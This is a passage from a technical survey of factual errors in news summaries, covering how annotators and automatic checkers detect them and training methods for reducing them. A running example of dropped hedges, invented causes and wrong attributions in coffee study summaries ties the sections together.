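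Errors about who said something fall under several types. A wrong name is an entity error, "she said" with no woman for "she" to refer to is a coreference error, and an invented quotation is an out-of-article error. None of the types fits well when a summary drops the attribution and states a source's claim as fact, as in "Coffee is protective".

A dropped hedge has no clear place either. Summary (a) only leaves words out, so an annotator has nothing false to mark. The full definition of a circumstance error includes "modality", which words such as "may" express, but the short definition mentions only location and time, and the example is a wrong year. An annotator would also have to treat a missing "suggests" as a wrong circumstance. This gap is surprising because dropping a hedge can present a possibility as a fact, and Pagnoni and colleagues begin by defining factuality as whether a text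 presents events as facts, possibilities or things that did not happen.

A summariser could drop half the hedges in its sources and still have a low FRANK error rate if it got the names, numbers and events right.

### Errors that annotators let through

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for errors in text that annotators had marked as faithful. They suspected that people judge a summary by its overall accuracy, even though one unsupported sentence should make it unfaithful. They had five small open models score each sentence, then compared the human verdict on the summary with each model's average sentence score and its lowest. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two of the four test sets, and for three of the five on the other two.

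Only two datasets gave a clear result, and neither is strong evidence about how people annotate news summaries. HaluEval has no human verdicts. It assumes that the reference summaries are faithful and pairs them with unfaithful ones written by ChatGPT. The other dataset consists mostly of answers to questions and similar texts. On CNN/DailyMail, the five models together rejected only 2% of the summaries that people had judged faithful.

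A second test by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to dropped hedges. They split sentences from two other datasets into single claims and looked for sentences that people had passed but in which all five models flagged a claim as unsupported. These made up 13.9% of the passed sentences in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench. The researchers checked ten from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. This suggests that about 5% of the passed sentences contained an error that all five models flagged, though 20 checks allow only a rough estimate.

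Several of the confirmed errors changed how certain or how broad a claim was. One sentence stated that a city "will provide" land for housing, but the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms. Another turned "the ayes have it" into unanimous support, and a third omitted that certain concentrations applied only to two laboratory systems. TofuEval's guidelines had a category for opinions stated as fact, so a suitable category evidently does not guarantee that annotators will catch such changes.

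Atasoy and colleagues also found reasons to doubt older labels. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check SummEval and QAGS-C, another set of news summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 SummEval cases and 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. If they could not settle a case, the models' votes counted towards the result. The original annotators had no such explanations, so the comparison favours the models.

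### Ambiguous sentences

Annotators may also disagree because a sentence has more than one reasonable reading. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* adds a third label for summaries that are faithful under one correct interpretation and unfaithful under another. Most of the 16 types of ambiguity in its taxonomy involve implicit reasoning (such as a common-sense inference), meaning (such as a vague word) or context (such as a merger of two separate topics).

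Linguists applied the taxonomy to 770 sentences from summaries of council meetings, and 131 (17%) received a final label of ambiguous. The counts by type add up to 155, so the breakdown is approximate. The linguists' agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was only about 0.40 at first. It rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case, but the higher figure no longer measures independent judgement.

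The taxonomy treats the errors in the coffee summaries very differently:

- **Inferred causes** are a source of ambiguity, in a leftover category for problems of context. Only three sentences received that label.
- **Missing qualifications** count as "decontextualization". In the example, an expert describes a hypothetical cyberattack, and the summary reports that she "warned" of power cuts lasting weeks.
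- **Wrong speakers** are plain errors, because an annotator can look up who said something.

In one of the examples, the source reports that older people who drank two or three cups of coffee a day did better on memory tests than people who drank none, and that the researchers warned they had not established a cause. The summary says coffee "may boost" memory. Under the taxonomy, this is a fair account because "suggests" and "may" preserve the caution. But on the claim strength scale, the claim has changed from correlational to conditionally causal.

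The paper recommends removing ambiguous sentences before testing checkers, including its own, which has several models debate a summary. This improves agreement between checkers and people. But it would also remove many inferred causes and missing qualifications from the test, so a checker could score well without having to detect them.

### Benign and unwanted additions

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, graded additions partly by whether a reader would mind them. Their annotators marked spans in summaries by ten models and gave each one of these labels:

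- **Questionable**: people may disagree about whether it is an error at all, as when "2 hours 45 minutes" becomes "almost 3 hours".
- **Benign**: the source does not support it, but knowledge or common sense does, and a reader would accept or welcome it. One example describes a university's student body as "diverse" when the source gives only figures.
- **Unwanted**: any other clear error, whether it contradicts the source or adds something unsupported.

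Each summary's overall grade was the grade of its worst span. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero. After the annotators discussed their differences, agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for separating unwanted summaries from consistent or benign ones, and 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a third class.

Which model ranks best depends on which grades are counted as errors. GPT-4o had the lowest share of summaries with unwanted content (39%), followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo (44%). If questionable and benign additions are also counted, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest share (62%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth place (49%) to joint seventh (84%). All these rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose passages where automatic checkers had disagreed about the summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* later reused the grades for a version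 with 75 articles.

FaithBench does cover lost hedges, at least in its instructions, which classify changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat" as unwanted. But the benign examples include changing "I ate a lot for lunch" to "Overeating causes obesity", which adds a causal claim. Whether an invented cause counts as benign therefore depends on whether the annotator already believes it. Someone who has read many headlines about the benefits of coffee might accept summary (b) for the same reason.

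In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) considered these grades too vague and replaced them with a test. If a sentence follows from the source only with outside knowledge, the annotator must cite a reliable web page that supplies it. For example, a reader of a golf article may have to know that a "green jacket" means winning the Masters. Of 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models, about 9% needed outside knowledge, about 15% were unfaithful and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful.

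This test is clearer, but Ding and colleagues' rule for quotations would miss some attribution errors. They treat quotations with a clear source as reliable and allow a summary to state the contents "with confidence". Only claims from anonymous sources have to keep their uncertainty. A summary that says "Coffee is protective" could therefore pass as faithful even though it drops the attribution to the National Coffee Board.

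### Inferences a good summary should make

Readers often want a summary to draw conclusions. Reporters leave out steps that readers can easily supply, and a short summary may have to state them to make sense. In one example from *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, a city's annual report lists a parking shortage among its challenges and announces a new parking garage in a later section. In the summary, the city is building the garage because demand exceeds supply. Almost anyone would draw that conclusion, and an editor might prefer this sentence to one that leaves the facts unconnected. Bao and colleagues also argue that users value the reasoning and knowledge that models add. If annotators penalised every inference, they would push developers towards models that copy, and summaries would become less useful.

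This argument is strong for conclusions that the source entails and for undisputed background, such as the meaning of a green jacket. It is weaker for causes and degrees of certainty, because the reporter may have left the conclusion out on purpose. A reporter who writes that a chief executive resigned the day after job cuts may have asked why and got no answer. In the coffee item, Dr Lee gives a reason not to infer a cause. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the reporter or the model drew a conclusion.

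A summary can also suggest a useful connection without stating it, as in "The city, where demand for parking exceeds supply, is building a new garage", which lets readers infer the reason. Annotators could accept harmless background and still answer separate questions about whether the summary changed a cause, a speaker or the certainty of a claim.

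## How automatic checkers detect errors and which ones they miss

Annotators can't compare every summary with its source, so researchers have built checkers to do it automatically. A checker takes a source and either a summary or a single sentence from it, and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers designed the early checkers mostly to catch wrong names, wrong numbers and invented facts, and some of their methods cannot detect a dropped hedge.

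Researchers test a checker by comparing its verdicts with annotators' labels. They often report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries passed + share of unfaithful summaries flagged)

Under balanced accuracy, a checker that passes every summary scores 50%, however many of the summaries are faithful. On a dataset like SummEval, where about 91% of the summaries count as faithful, the same checker would score about 91% on ordinary accuracy despite detecting no errors. Both measures are calculated against the annotators' labels, so a checker loses points if it flags a missing "may" that the annotators overlooked.

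### Entailment checkers

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker called FactCC, which takes a whole article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence "consistent" or "inconsistent". No large collection of labelled summaries existed, so they made about a million training examples from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. For consistent examples, they left a sentence unchanged or paraphrased it by machine-translating it into another language and back. For inconsistent ones, they swapped a name, number or pronoun for a different one, or added or removed a "not".

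These rules cover errors like summary (c) of the coffee item, "Coffee is protective, said Dr Lee". One of the paper's examples replaces the name of a football coach who is speaking, and the same kind of swap would attribute the National Coffee Board's statement to Dr Lee. But no rule targets hedges or attributions, or turns a correlation into a cause. One training step even works against detecting dropped hedges. To prepare FactCC for garbled summaries, the researchers duplicated or deleted random words in the training sentences without changing the labels, so a consistent sentence that lost its "may" was still labelled consistent.

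On 503 sentences from real summaries, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 52% for the same model trained on ordinary entailment data. It did worse on other datasets in later tests, scoring 59% on FRANK and 58% on Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett's *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that simple artificial errors do not resemble the errors models make on XSum. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) also calls rule-made training data a bottleneck, because it is hard to write a rule for every type of error.

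In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) returned to ordinary entailment models, which earlier researchers had found little better than guessing at this task. These models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and can fail on whole articles. In one example, a model gave a 0.91 probability that an article entailed a summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. Laban and colleagues therefore split both texts into sentences and ran the model on every pair of article and summary sentences.

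Let *E*ᵢⱼ be the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*. In the zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no further training, the score of a summary with *N* sentences is

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

For each summary sentence, the program keeps the probability from the source sentence that supports it best, and then averages these values. Suppose a summary of the coffee item has three sentences: "Diet may explain the association, said Dr Lee", then summary (b), "Drinking coffee cuts the risk of gout by 12%, a study suggests", and then summary (c). The probabilities below are invented:

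| Source sentence | Sentence about diet | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's finding | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Dr Lee's comment | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The Board's statement | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| **Highest** | **0.97** | **0.72** | **0.40** |

The score is (0.97 + 0.72 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.70, although two of the three sentences are unfaithful. In Laban and colleagues' own example, the highest values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67 even though one sentence has no support. Whether such a score passes depends on a threshold that Laban and colleagues set separately for each dataset.

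Besides the problem with averaging, the program keeps only one value per column and so ignores everything else in the source. Dr Lee's remark about diet is the best reason to reject (b), but it is in a different row from the 0.72, so it has no effect on the score. Splitting the text also separates pronouns from names, so a sentence with a quotation may not show who "she" is.

Summary (a), which only drops "a study of 40,000 people suggests", would probably score close to 1, even though "a study suggests that coffee drinkers get less gout" does not entail that coffee drinkers get less gout. Durmus and colleagues point out that entailment models may rely on shared words, and every word in (a) comes from the source. One model they tested gave a score of 73% to a summary saying that inspectors rated a hospital ward "inadequate", when the source sentence mentioned only staff under "considerable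 pressure".

A second version of SummaC uses a small trained layer that takes in all the values in a column instead of only the highest. This raised average balanced accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%, compared with 62.8% for FactCC. Laban and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples, which included swapped names and added "nots" but no missing hedges.

### Question-answering checkers

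Another way to compare two texts is to check whether the same questions have the same answers in both. Durmus and colleagues' FEQA picks out the names and noun phrases in a summary sentence, and a fine-tuned BART model turns each one into a question with that phrase as the answer. A question-answering model then looks for the answer in the source. The score is the average word overlap, measured as F1, between the answers from the source and the phrases from the summary.

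*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a similar checker, QAGS. It generates up to 100 questions from the summary, keeps the 20 most probable, and has a reading model answer each one from the summary and again from the source.

Here is how the method might work on the four faulty coffee summaries. The questions and answers are invented:

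| Summary | Question | Answer from summary | Answer from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | How much less likely were coffee drinkers to develop gout? | 12% | 12% |
| (b) | What cuts the risk of gout? | coffee | coffee |
| (c) | Who said coffee is protective? | Dr Lee | the National Coffee Board |
| (d) | In which country were coffee drinkers less likely to develop gout? | Denmark | no answer |

The wrong speaker and the invented country produce mismatched answers, but the false cause in (b) does not, because it is in the question rather than the answer. "What cuts the risk of gout?" presupposes that something does, and coffee is the only candidate in the source. The dropped hedge in (a) is even harder to detect this way because the answers are always names and noun phrases, never words like "may" or "suggests". A missing attribution can go undetected for the same reason. "Coffee is protective"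 leads to the question "What is protective?", and the answer from both texts is "coffee".

A good reading model could still catch a false cause by finding no answer in the source. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a rugby player was sent to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, but in the summary he was sent to "Leeds Rhino". The model found no answer in the article to the question of who was sent there, which exposed the error. Summary (b) is harder to catch, because the source links coffee with less gout and quotes someone who calls it protective.

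Questions drawn from the source instead of the summary could reveal a lost caveat. For example, "What may explain the association?" can be answered from the coffee item ("diet") but not from summary (b). QuestEval, a later checker, uses questions from both texts. The drawback of using source questions is that every omission leaves some unanswered, including harmless omissions that keep a summary short.

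QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On XSum, the QAGS correlation was only 0.17. Durmus and colleagues report correlations of 0.32 and 0.26 for FEQA, but they used different summaries and judgements, so the figures don't show which checker is better.

Some of FEQA's mistakes come from its components. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of its questions by hand and found that 94% were mostly grammatical and correct, but the reading model behaved correctly on only 78%. Comparing answers by word overlap adds more errors. "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" name the same man, but their F1 score is only 0.4 if every word counts.

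### Results by type of error

A checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss a rare type of error. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, therefore measured how often checkers caught particular types of error. They combined nine sets of annotated news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and classified the errors by whether they were intrinsic or extrinsic, and by whether they were in a noun phrase or a predicate (the verb and what goes with it).

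Under this scheme, the wrong speaker in (c) is an intrinsic noun-phrase error, "cuts the risk" in (b) is an intrinsic predicate error, and Denmark in (d) is an extrinsic noun-phrase error. Summary (a) again doesn't clearly fit any category. Tang and colleagues also left out errors in the links between statements, such as a false "because", since these were uncommon and missing from most of the datasets.

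The table shows recall, the percentage of faulty summaries of each type that a checker flagged. QAFactEval is another question-answering checker. The last row gives results for an early version of ChatGPT, which only had to say whether a summary was consistent.

| Checker | CNN/DM: intrinsic noun | Intrinsic predicate | Extrinsic noun | XSum: intrinsic noun | Intrinsic predicate | Extrinsic noun |
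|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 66 | 72 | 82 | 50 | 58 | 49 |
| SummaC, trained | 63 | 65 | 76 | 54 | 63 | 65 |
| QuestEval | 63 | 50 | 72 | 33 | 44 | 41 |
| QAFactEval | 56 | 52 | 79 | 67 | 75 | 55 |
| ChatGPT | 56 | 45 | 63 | 83 | 86 | 74 |

On CNN/DailyMail, all five checkers caught added names and things more often than distortions of the article's content, a category that includes dropped hedges, invented causes and changed attributions. Both question-answering checkers caught only about half of the intrinsic predicate errors in that dataset, which fits their difficulty with verbs, though this group had just 60 summaries. The pattern was different on XSum, where QAFactEval did better on predicates than on nouns.

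A checker can achieve high recall by flagging too many summaries. ChatGPT flagged 74% to 86% of these errors on XSum, but its balanced accuracy on that dataset was only 60% to 69%, so it must also have flagged many faithful summaries.

About nine in ten of the summaries in this comparison came from models older than BART and PEGASUS, and those older models often made obvious mistakes. Newer models' errors were harder to find, at least on CNN/DailyMail, where the checkers' average balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower for the group that includes BART and PEGASUS than for the oldest summarisers. QAFactEval's accuracy fell from 80% to 62%. When each checker had to use a single threshold for all the newer summaries in a dataset, none scored above about 70% on either dataset.

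More recent comparisons are less informative about types of error. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten large language models and five specialised checkers, but the only possible answers were "faithful" and "hallucinated". They explain that current datasets have no common scheme for finer categories. The evidence on which errors checkers miss is therefore much older than the evidence on their overall accuracy.

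### Small models trained on harder examples

By 2024, large language models could write more realistic training errors than FactCC's rules. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how to use them to train a checker with 770 million parameters, which matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. The main recipe starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
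3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which gives a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing. If the rest no longer supports the fact, this gives an unsupported example.

Suppose a summary claims that coffee drinkers in Dr Lee's study got less gout. The source document might report in one sentence that people who drank three cups a day got less gout, and in another that Dr Lee led the study that found this. If the second sentence is removed, the claim is no longer supported, even though nearly all its words are still in the document. A checker trained on both versions of such documents has to look for support for every part of a claim and can't rely on shared vocabulary.

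*MiniCheck* also uses real documents, from which the researchers delete one sentence at a time. Both methods remove evidence for an unchanged claim, whereas a summariser that drops a hedge strengthens the claim itself. Removing evidence can produce the same mismatch. For example, if a document reports an early study and then a trial that confirmed it, deleting the trial leaves a firm claim with only tentative support. But neither method is designed to create such cases, or to turn a correlation into a cause.

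Si and colleagues built their own checker, FaithLens, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and it explains its verdicts. They started with existing training data, including examples made with *MiniCheck*'s methods, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write an explanation and a verdict for each example. They kept an example only if the verdict was right, the explanation made the correct answer more probable for Llama, and the example helped Llama with a varied set of other examples. After training Llama on these, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. FaithLens received one point each for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led a copy of Llama without this training to the correct verdict.

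The table gives macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful texts. The last column covers all 12 datasets, most of which contain texts other than summaries, such as answers to questions. *MiniCheck* here is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Broadcast interviews | Council meetings | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
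| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 86.1 |

FaithLens scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.2 overall, a lead too small to mean much, and GPT-5.2 did better on CNN/DailyMail. Checking 1,200 texts cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The prompted models from before 2025 were weak on news, so a study that used GPT-4o to count errors in news summaries probably miscounted.

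These scores come from a 2025 test, but its news summaries are older. LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced and Si and colleagues reused, takes its CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries from fine-tuned models of the BART generation. A checker can therefore score well on these summaries without being tested on any written by a large language model. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark, after other researchers had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. The cleaning may also have removed some examples of missing qualifications and inferred causes.

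### Judges that debate

An LLM judge needs no special training. In the simplest version, the user gives the model the source and the summary and asks whether the summary is faithful. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* reports that such judges often miss errors in fluent text, but can find them when told that the summary is unfaithful. The paper's debate method uses this finding.

Four copies of a model debate whether a summary is faithful. Two start with the assigned opinion that it is, and two with the opinion that it is not. In each round, every copy reads the previous arguments in random order and writes a verdict with reasons. The debate ends when all four agree, or after three rounds. If they still disagree, more copies of the model read the final arguments and decide by majority vote.

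With Llama 3 70B as the model, the balanced accuracies were as follows:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Council meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 60.2% | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Debate without assigned opinions | 60.3% | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Debate with assigned opinions | 66.9% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Three such debates, with a vote | 69.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

Most of the gain came from assigning opinions, since debate without assigned opinions hardly beat a single question. The method caught more errors but also rejected more faithful summaries. It also takes a lot of computation, since one debate can take 12 arguments before the final vote and three debates can take 36.

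A debate might help catch dropped hedges. A copy of the model that has to argue against summary (a) will find no wrong name or number, so the obvious objection is the missing "a study suggests". Having to object could also lead the model to raise petty objections to a faithful summary. The paper gives no results by type of error, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

### Thirty questions instead of one

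*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) splits the judgement into 30 questions, six each on factual accuracy, contradictions, support for claims, misrepresentation and certainty. A language model wrote the questions from a description of the task, and several are near-duplicates. The four groups other than certainty each also include a question about presenting speculation as fact. Other questions cover false causes and claims credited to the wrong person.

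A judge scores each question from 1 to 10, and a program averages the six scores in each of five groups. A small neural network turns these averages into a verdict. The researchers trained this network only on English examples with human labels and tested it on other languages.

The grouping makes some errors more visible than others. Suppose each question is scored from 1 (a serious problem) to 10 (no problem). Summary (a) could score 1 on four of the six certainty questions, because it drops a hedge, omits the study, sounds definite and turns a provisional finding into a fact. If it scored 10 on the other two, the group's average would be 4. The three questions about causes are each in a different group. If summary (b) scored 1 on the cause question in one of these groups and 10 on the other five questions, that group's average would be 8.5.

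The network also learns from annotators' labels how much weight to give each group. If the annotators do not mark dropped hedges as errors, the network will learn to give the certainty scores little weight, even if those scores are accurate.

The researchers tested the method on mFACE, a set of summaries of BBC news articles in several languages. These are average balanced accuracies over eight languages other than English, most of them calculated from the paper's results for each language:

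| Judge | One question | 30 questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235B | 70.1% | 74.9% | 4.8 |
| Llama, 70B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 71.3% | 74.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 74.5% | 74.8% | 0.3 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 78.9% for the largest Qwen judge on the same dataset and does not explain the difference.)

The gain seems to depend on the judge. The larger gpt-oss model did about as well with one question as the largest Qwen model did with 30. Results also varied by language. For the largest Qwen judge, balanced accuracy rose by about 8 points in French and Spanish but fell by 2.5 in Burmese.

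Most of the improvement came from the questions, not the trained network. The largest Qwen judge reached 74.3% when it based the verdict on its own 30 scores, so splitting up the task helps even without labelled examples. More discussion does not always help. ChatEval, an older debate method without assigned opinions of this kind, scored only 64.4% with the same model, well below the model's score when asked a single question.

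The paper does not report how many dropped hedges, false causes or wrong attributions the judge caught. The certainty questions are much closer to these errors than anything in FactCC or FEQA, but the judge could still miss the errors they cover. A direct test would take faithful news summaries, remove one hedge from each, and count how often the certainty score fell.

### What a leaderboard's error rate measures

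Leaderboards use checkers to rank summarisers, so they miss the same errors the checkers miss. In Vectara's 2025 ranking, the lowest rate of detected unsupported material was 3.3%. Such rates are useful for comparing how often models add material that the checker can recognise as unsupported, but they don't measure the share of summaries that contain an error.

Let *e* be the share of summaries with an error, *t* the share of those that the checker flags, and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake. The leaderboard then reports

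*r* = *t* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose that two summarisers each make an error in 5% of summaries, and that the checker wrongly flags 2% of faithful ones. The first summariser invents facts, and the checker catches 80% of these errors, so its reported rate is 5.9%. The second drops hedges, and the checker catches only 10% of these, so its rate is 2.4%. The second summariser would rank far higher without being any more faithful. (All these numbers are invented, because nobody has published *t* separately for hedges, causes and attributions.)

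Even a fairly accurate checker will give an editor mostly false warnings if few summaries are unfaithful. A checker that correctly classifies 80% of faithful and 80% of unfaithful summaries has a balanced accuracy of 80%, higher than most of the checkers above. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, it will flag 40 of them along with 190 faithful ones, so about five in six of its warnings will be false.

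Copying also makes it easier to achieve a low rate of detected errors. A model that shortens source sentences by deleting their openings and endings, where attributions and hedges often appear, will produce summaries like (a), in which an entailment checker will flag few errors.

More specialised tools exist for dropped hedges (Belem and colleagues' certainty judge) and invented causes (Wright and Augenstein's classifier for causal claims). A leaderboard could use them only after matching each claim in a summary with the right source sentence. To catch changed attributions, a question-answering checker could generate the question "Who said this?" for every claim in a summary. It would have to include claims that the summary attributes to nobody, which FEQA and QAGS do not do.

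## Reducing errors through training and decoding

Researchers have tried to make summarisers more faithful at every stage, from selecting training data to choosing each word in a summary. Most of the methods below date from 2020 to 2023, and their developers tested them on BART and similar models. Filtering, training on marked errors and preference optimisation are still in use with large language models. None of the studies reports separate results for hedges, causal wording or attribution, so readers can only infer a method's effect on these from how it works.

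### Filtering the training data

If reference summaries teach a model to add facts, one remedy is to delete the worst of them, though how much there is to delete depends on the dataset. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) checked reference summaries word by word. The source did not directly support about 18% of the words in XSum's summaries and 24% in a new collection of descriptions of scientific concepts, compared with 2% in CNN/DailyMail. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 summaries for each news dataset and ten for the scientific one. They also give the share of words rather than summaries, which is why they are much lower than Maynez and colleagues' finding that about three quarters of XSum's references contain an error.

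Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested filtering the training data for T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They removed every XSum training pair that failed an entailment checker, which left 60% of the pairs. Raters judged 27.3% of the model's summaries faithful without filtering and 31.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They thought 61.6% of the summaries covered the main information without filtering and 61.3% with it.

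The filter was probably too lenient. The same raters found only 23.6% of the BBC's own summaries fully supported. If that share holds for the training set, at least about six in ten of the pairs the checker kept had a reference that was not fully supported.

Other filters can lower scores more. Goyal and Durrett trained a BART model only on the parts of XSum that passed their own checker. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) found that this model scored lower than ordinary BART on ROUGE-L (30.4 against 37.1) and slightly lower on two checkers.

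Filtering with an entailment checker would probably do little for hedges, since such checkers tend to pass sentences that have lost one.

### Ignoring what the model finds hard to predict

Loss truncation filters the data during training and needs no checker. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the openings of news articles with their headlines. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text, such as the "Thursday" in a headline about a Microsoft launch. The model's average loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on those that the text entailed. A high loss, which training already computes, is therefore a warning sign that the text doesn't support the reference headline.

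The method has three steps:

1. Train on all the data for a while, so that the model learns to write fluently and its losses become informative.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold that a chosen share *c* of them exceeds.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the threshold, so that the model learns nothing from it.

Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6, far above the 35% of headlines that needed new facts, so the method must also have discarded many good ones. Raters scored how much of each headline's information was in the article. The new method scored 3.79, an ordinary model with beam search scored 3.51, and the human headlines scored 3.63.

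That result came from combining truncation with a selection step, in which the model writes many headlines and picks one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not have raters judge the accuracy of either part alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from truncation. They measured a loss of diversity but not of informativeness. Truncation lowered the diversity score from the ordinary model's 0.98 to 0.88, and adding the selection step lowered it to 0.12.

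Loss truncation would probably keep a reference summary that changes "suggests" to "shows", because one mildly surprising word adds little to a sentence's loss, much less than an invented name does.

Later researchers truncated the loss on single tokens instead of whole examples. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, also replaced the loss as the warning sign. Their method, MUFASSA, measures how much a word depends on the article:

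*m*(*y*ᵢ) = *p*(*y*ᵢ | earlier words, article) − *p*′(*y*ᵢ | earlier words, damaged article)

Here *p* and *p*′ come from two summarisers, one trained on normal articles and one on damaged ones. For names, the damaged version has every name masked. For verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, its words are in random order, and for most other words it is empty. If a word is almost as likely without the relevant information, the model is probably not getting it from the article. In one example, the first name of the Scottish politician Kezia Dugdale, which the article never gave, had a probability of 0.924 with the full article and 0.949 with the names masked. Its score was −0.025, so MUFASSA flagged it.

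The best version deletes flagged words from the training summary, so that "A 90-year-old man" might become "A man". Raters scored summaries of 80 XSum articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Faithfulness rose from 3.32 for BART to 3.59, and coverage of important information rose from 3.22 to 3.35. Ordinary truncation of single tokens reached only 3.41 for faithfulness. Coherence fell slightly, from 5.00 to 4.92, as did ROUGE-L, from 37.2 to 34.7.

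Deleting words is safe when they only add detail, as "90-year-old" does. But a "may" that the model could have predicted without the article might also get a low score, and deleting it would train the model on a stronger claim.

A hedge disappears in one of the paper's examples. BART wrote that the rugby player Keelan Giles "could make his Wales debut". With ordinary token truncation, the model wrote that he "has been named" in the team, although the article called the vacancy only "a great opportunity" for him. With deletion, it wrote that he "is in line to replace" an injured teammate. Cao and colleagues discuss the summaries' unsupported mention of a tournament but not the change in certainty.

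### Learning from faulty summaries

A model that sees only reference summaries never learns what a bad summary looks like. Cao and Wang's method, CLIFF, adds faulty summaries to the training data. They made them in four ways:

- They swapped a name in the reference for another of the same type from the article.
- They masked a name, or two related phrases, and had BART fill the gap without seeing the article.
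- They gave a summariser the article and the start of the reference, and had it write the rest.
- They took a summariser's own output if it had been unsure about the first token of a name or number.

For example, the reference described an owl found "emaciated in Flintshire", which was changed to "dead in London". The good examples were the reference and a paraphrase made by translating it into German and back.

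CLIFF then adds a contrastive loss to the usual one. In simplified form, for two good summaries with internal representations *h*₁ and *h*₂, it is

−log [ exp(*s*(*h*₁, *h*₂)) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*h*₁, *h*ₖ)) ]

where *s* measures how similar two representations are and the sum covers the other good summary and all the faulty ones. The loss falls as the good summaries become more similar to each other than to the faulty ones.

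The best version used the summariser's low-confidence output. On 100 XSum articles, raters found its summaries more faithful than ordinary BART's in 31.3% of comparisons and less faithful in 7.0%. They rated its summaries more informative in 8.7% and less informative in 13.0%. On CNN/DailyMail, its summaries were more faithful in 20.0% of comparisons and less faithful in 2.3%, and more informative in 15.7% and less informative in 8.7%.

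These rules would miss most of the errors in the coffee summaries. CLIFF would not produce the error in summary (c), which attributes the National Coffee Board's claim to Dr Lee, because it swaps people only for people and organisations only for organisations. It could produce an error like ChatGPT's confusion of Zelensky with his minister, because both are people. Summary (a) only leaves words out, and none of the rules is designed to do that.

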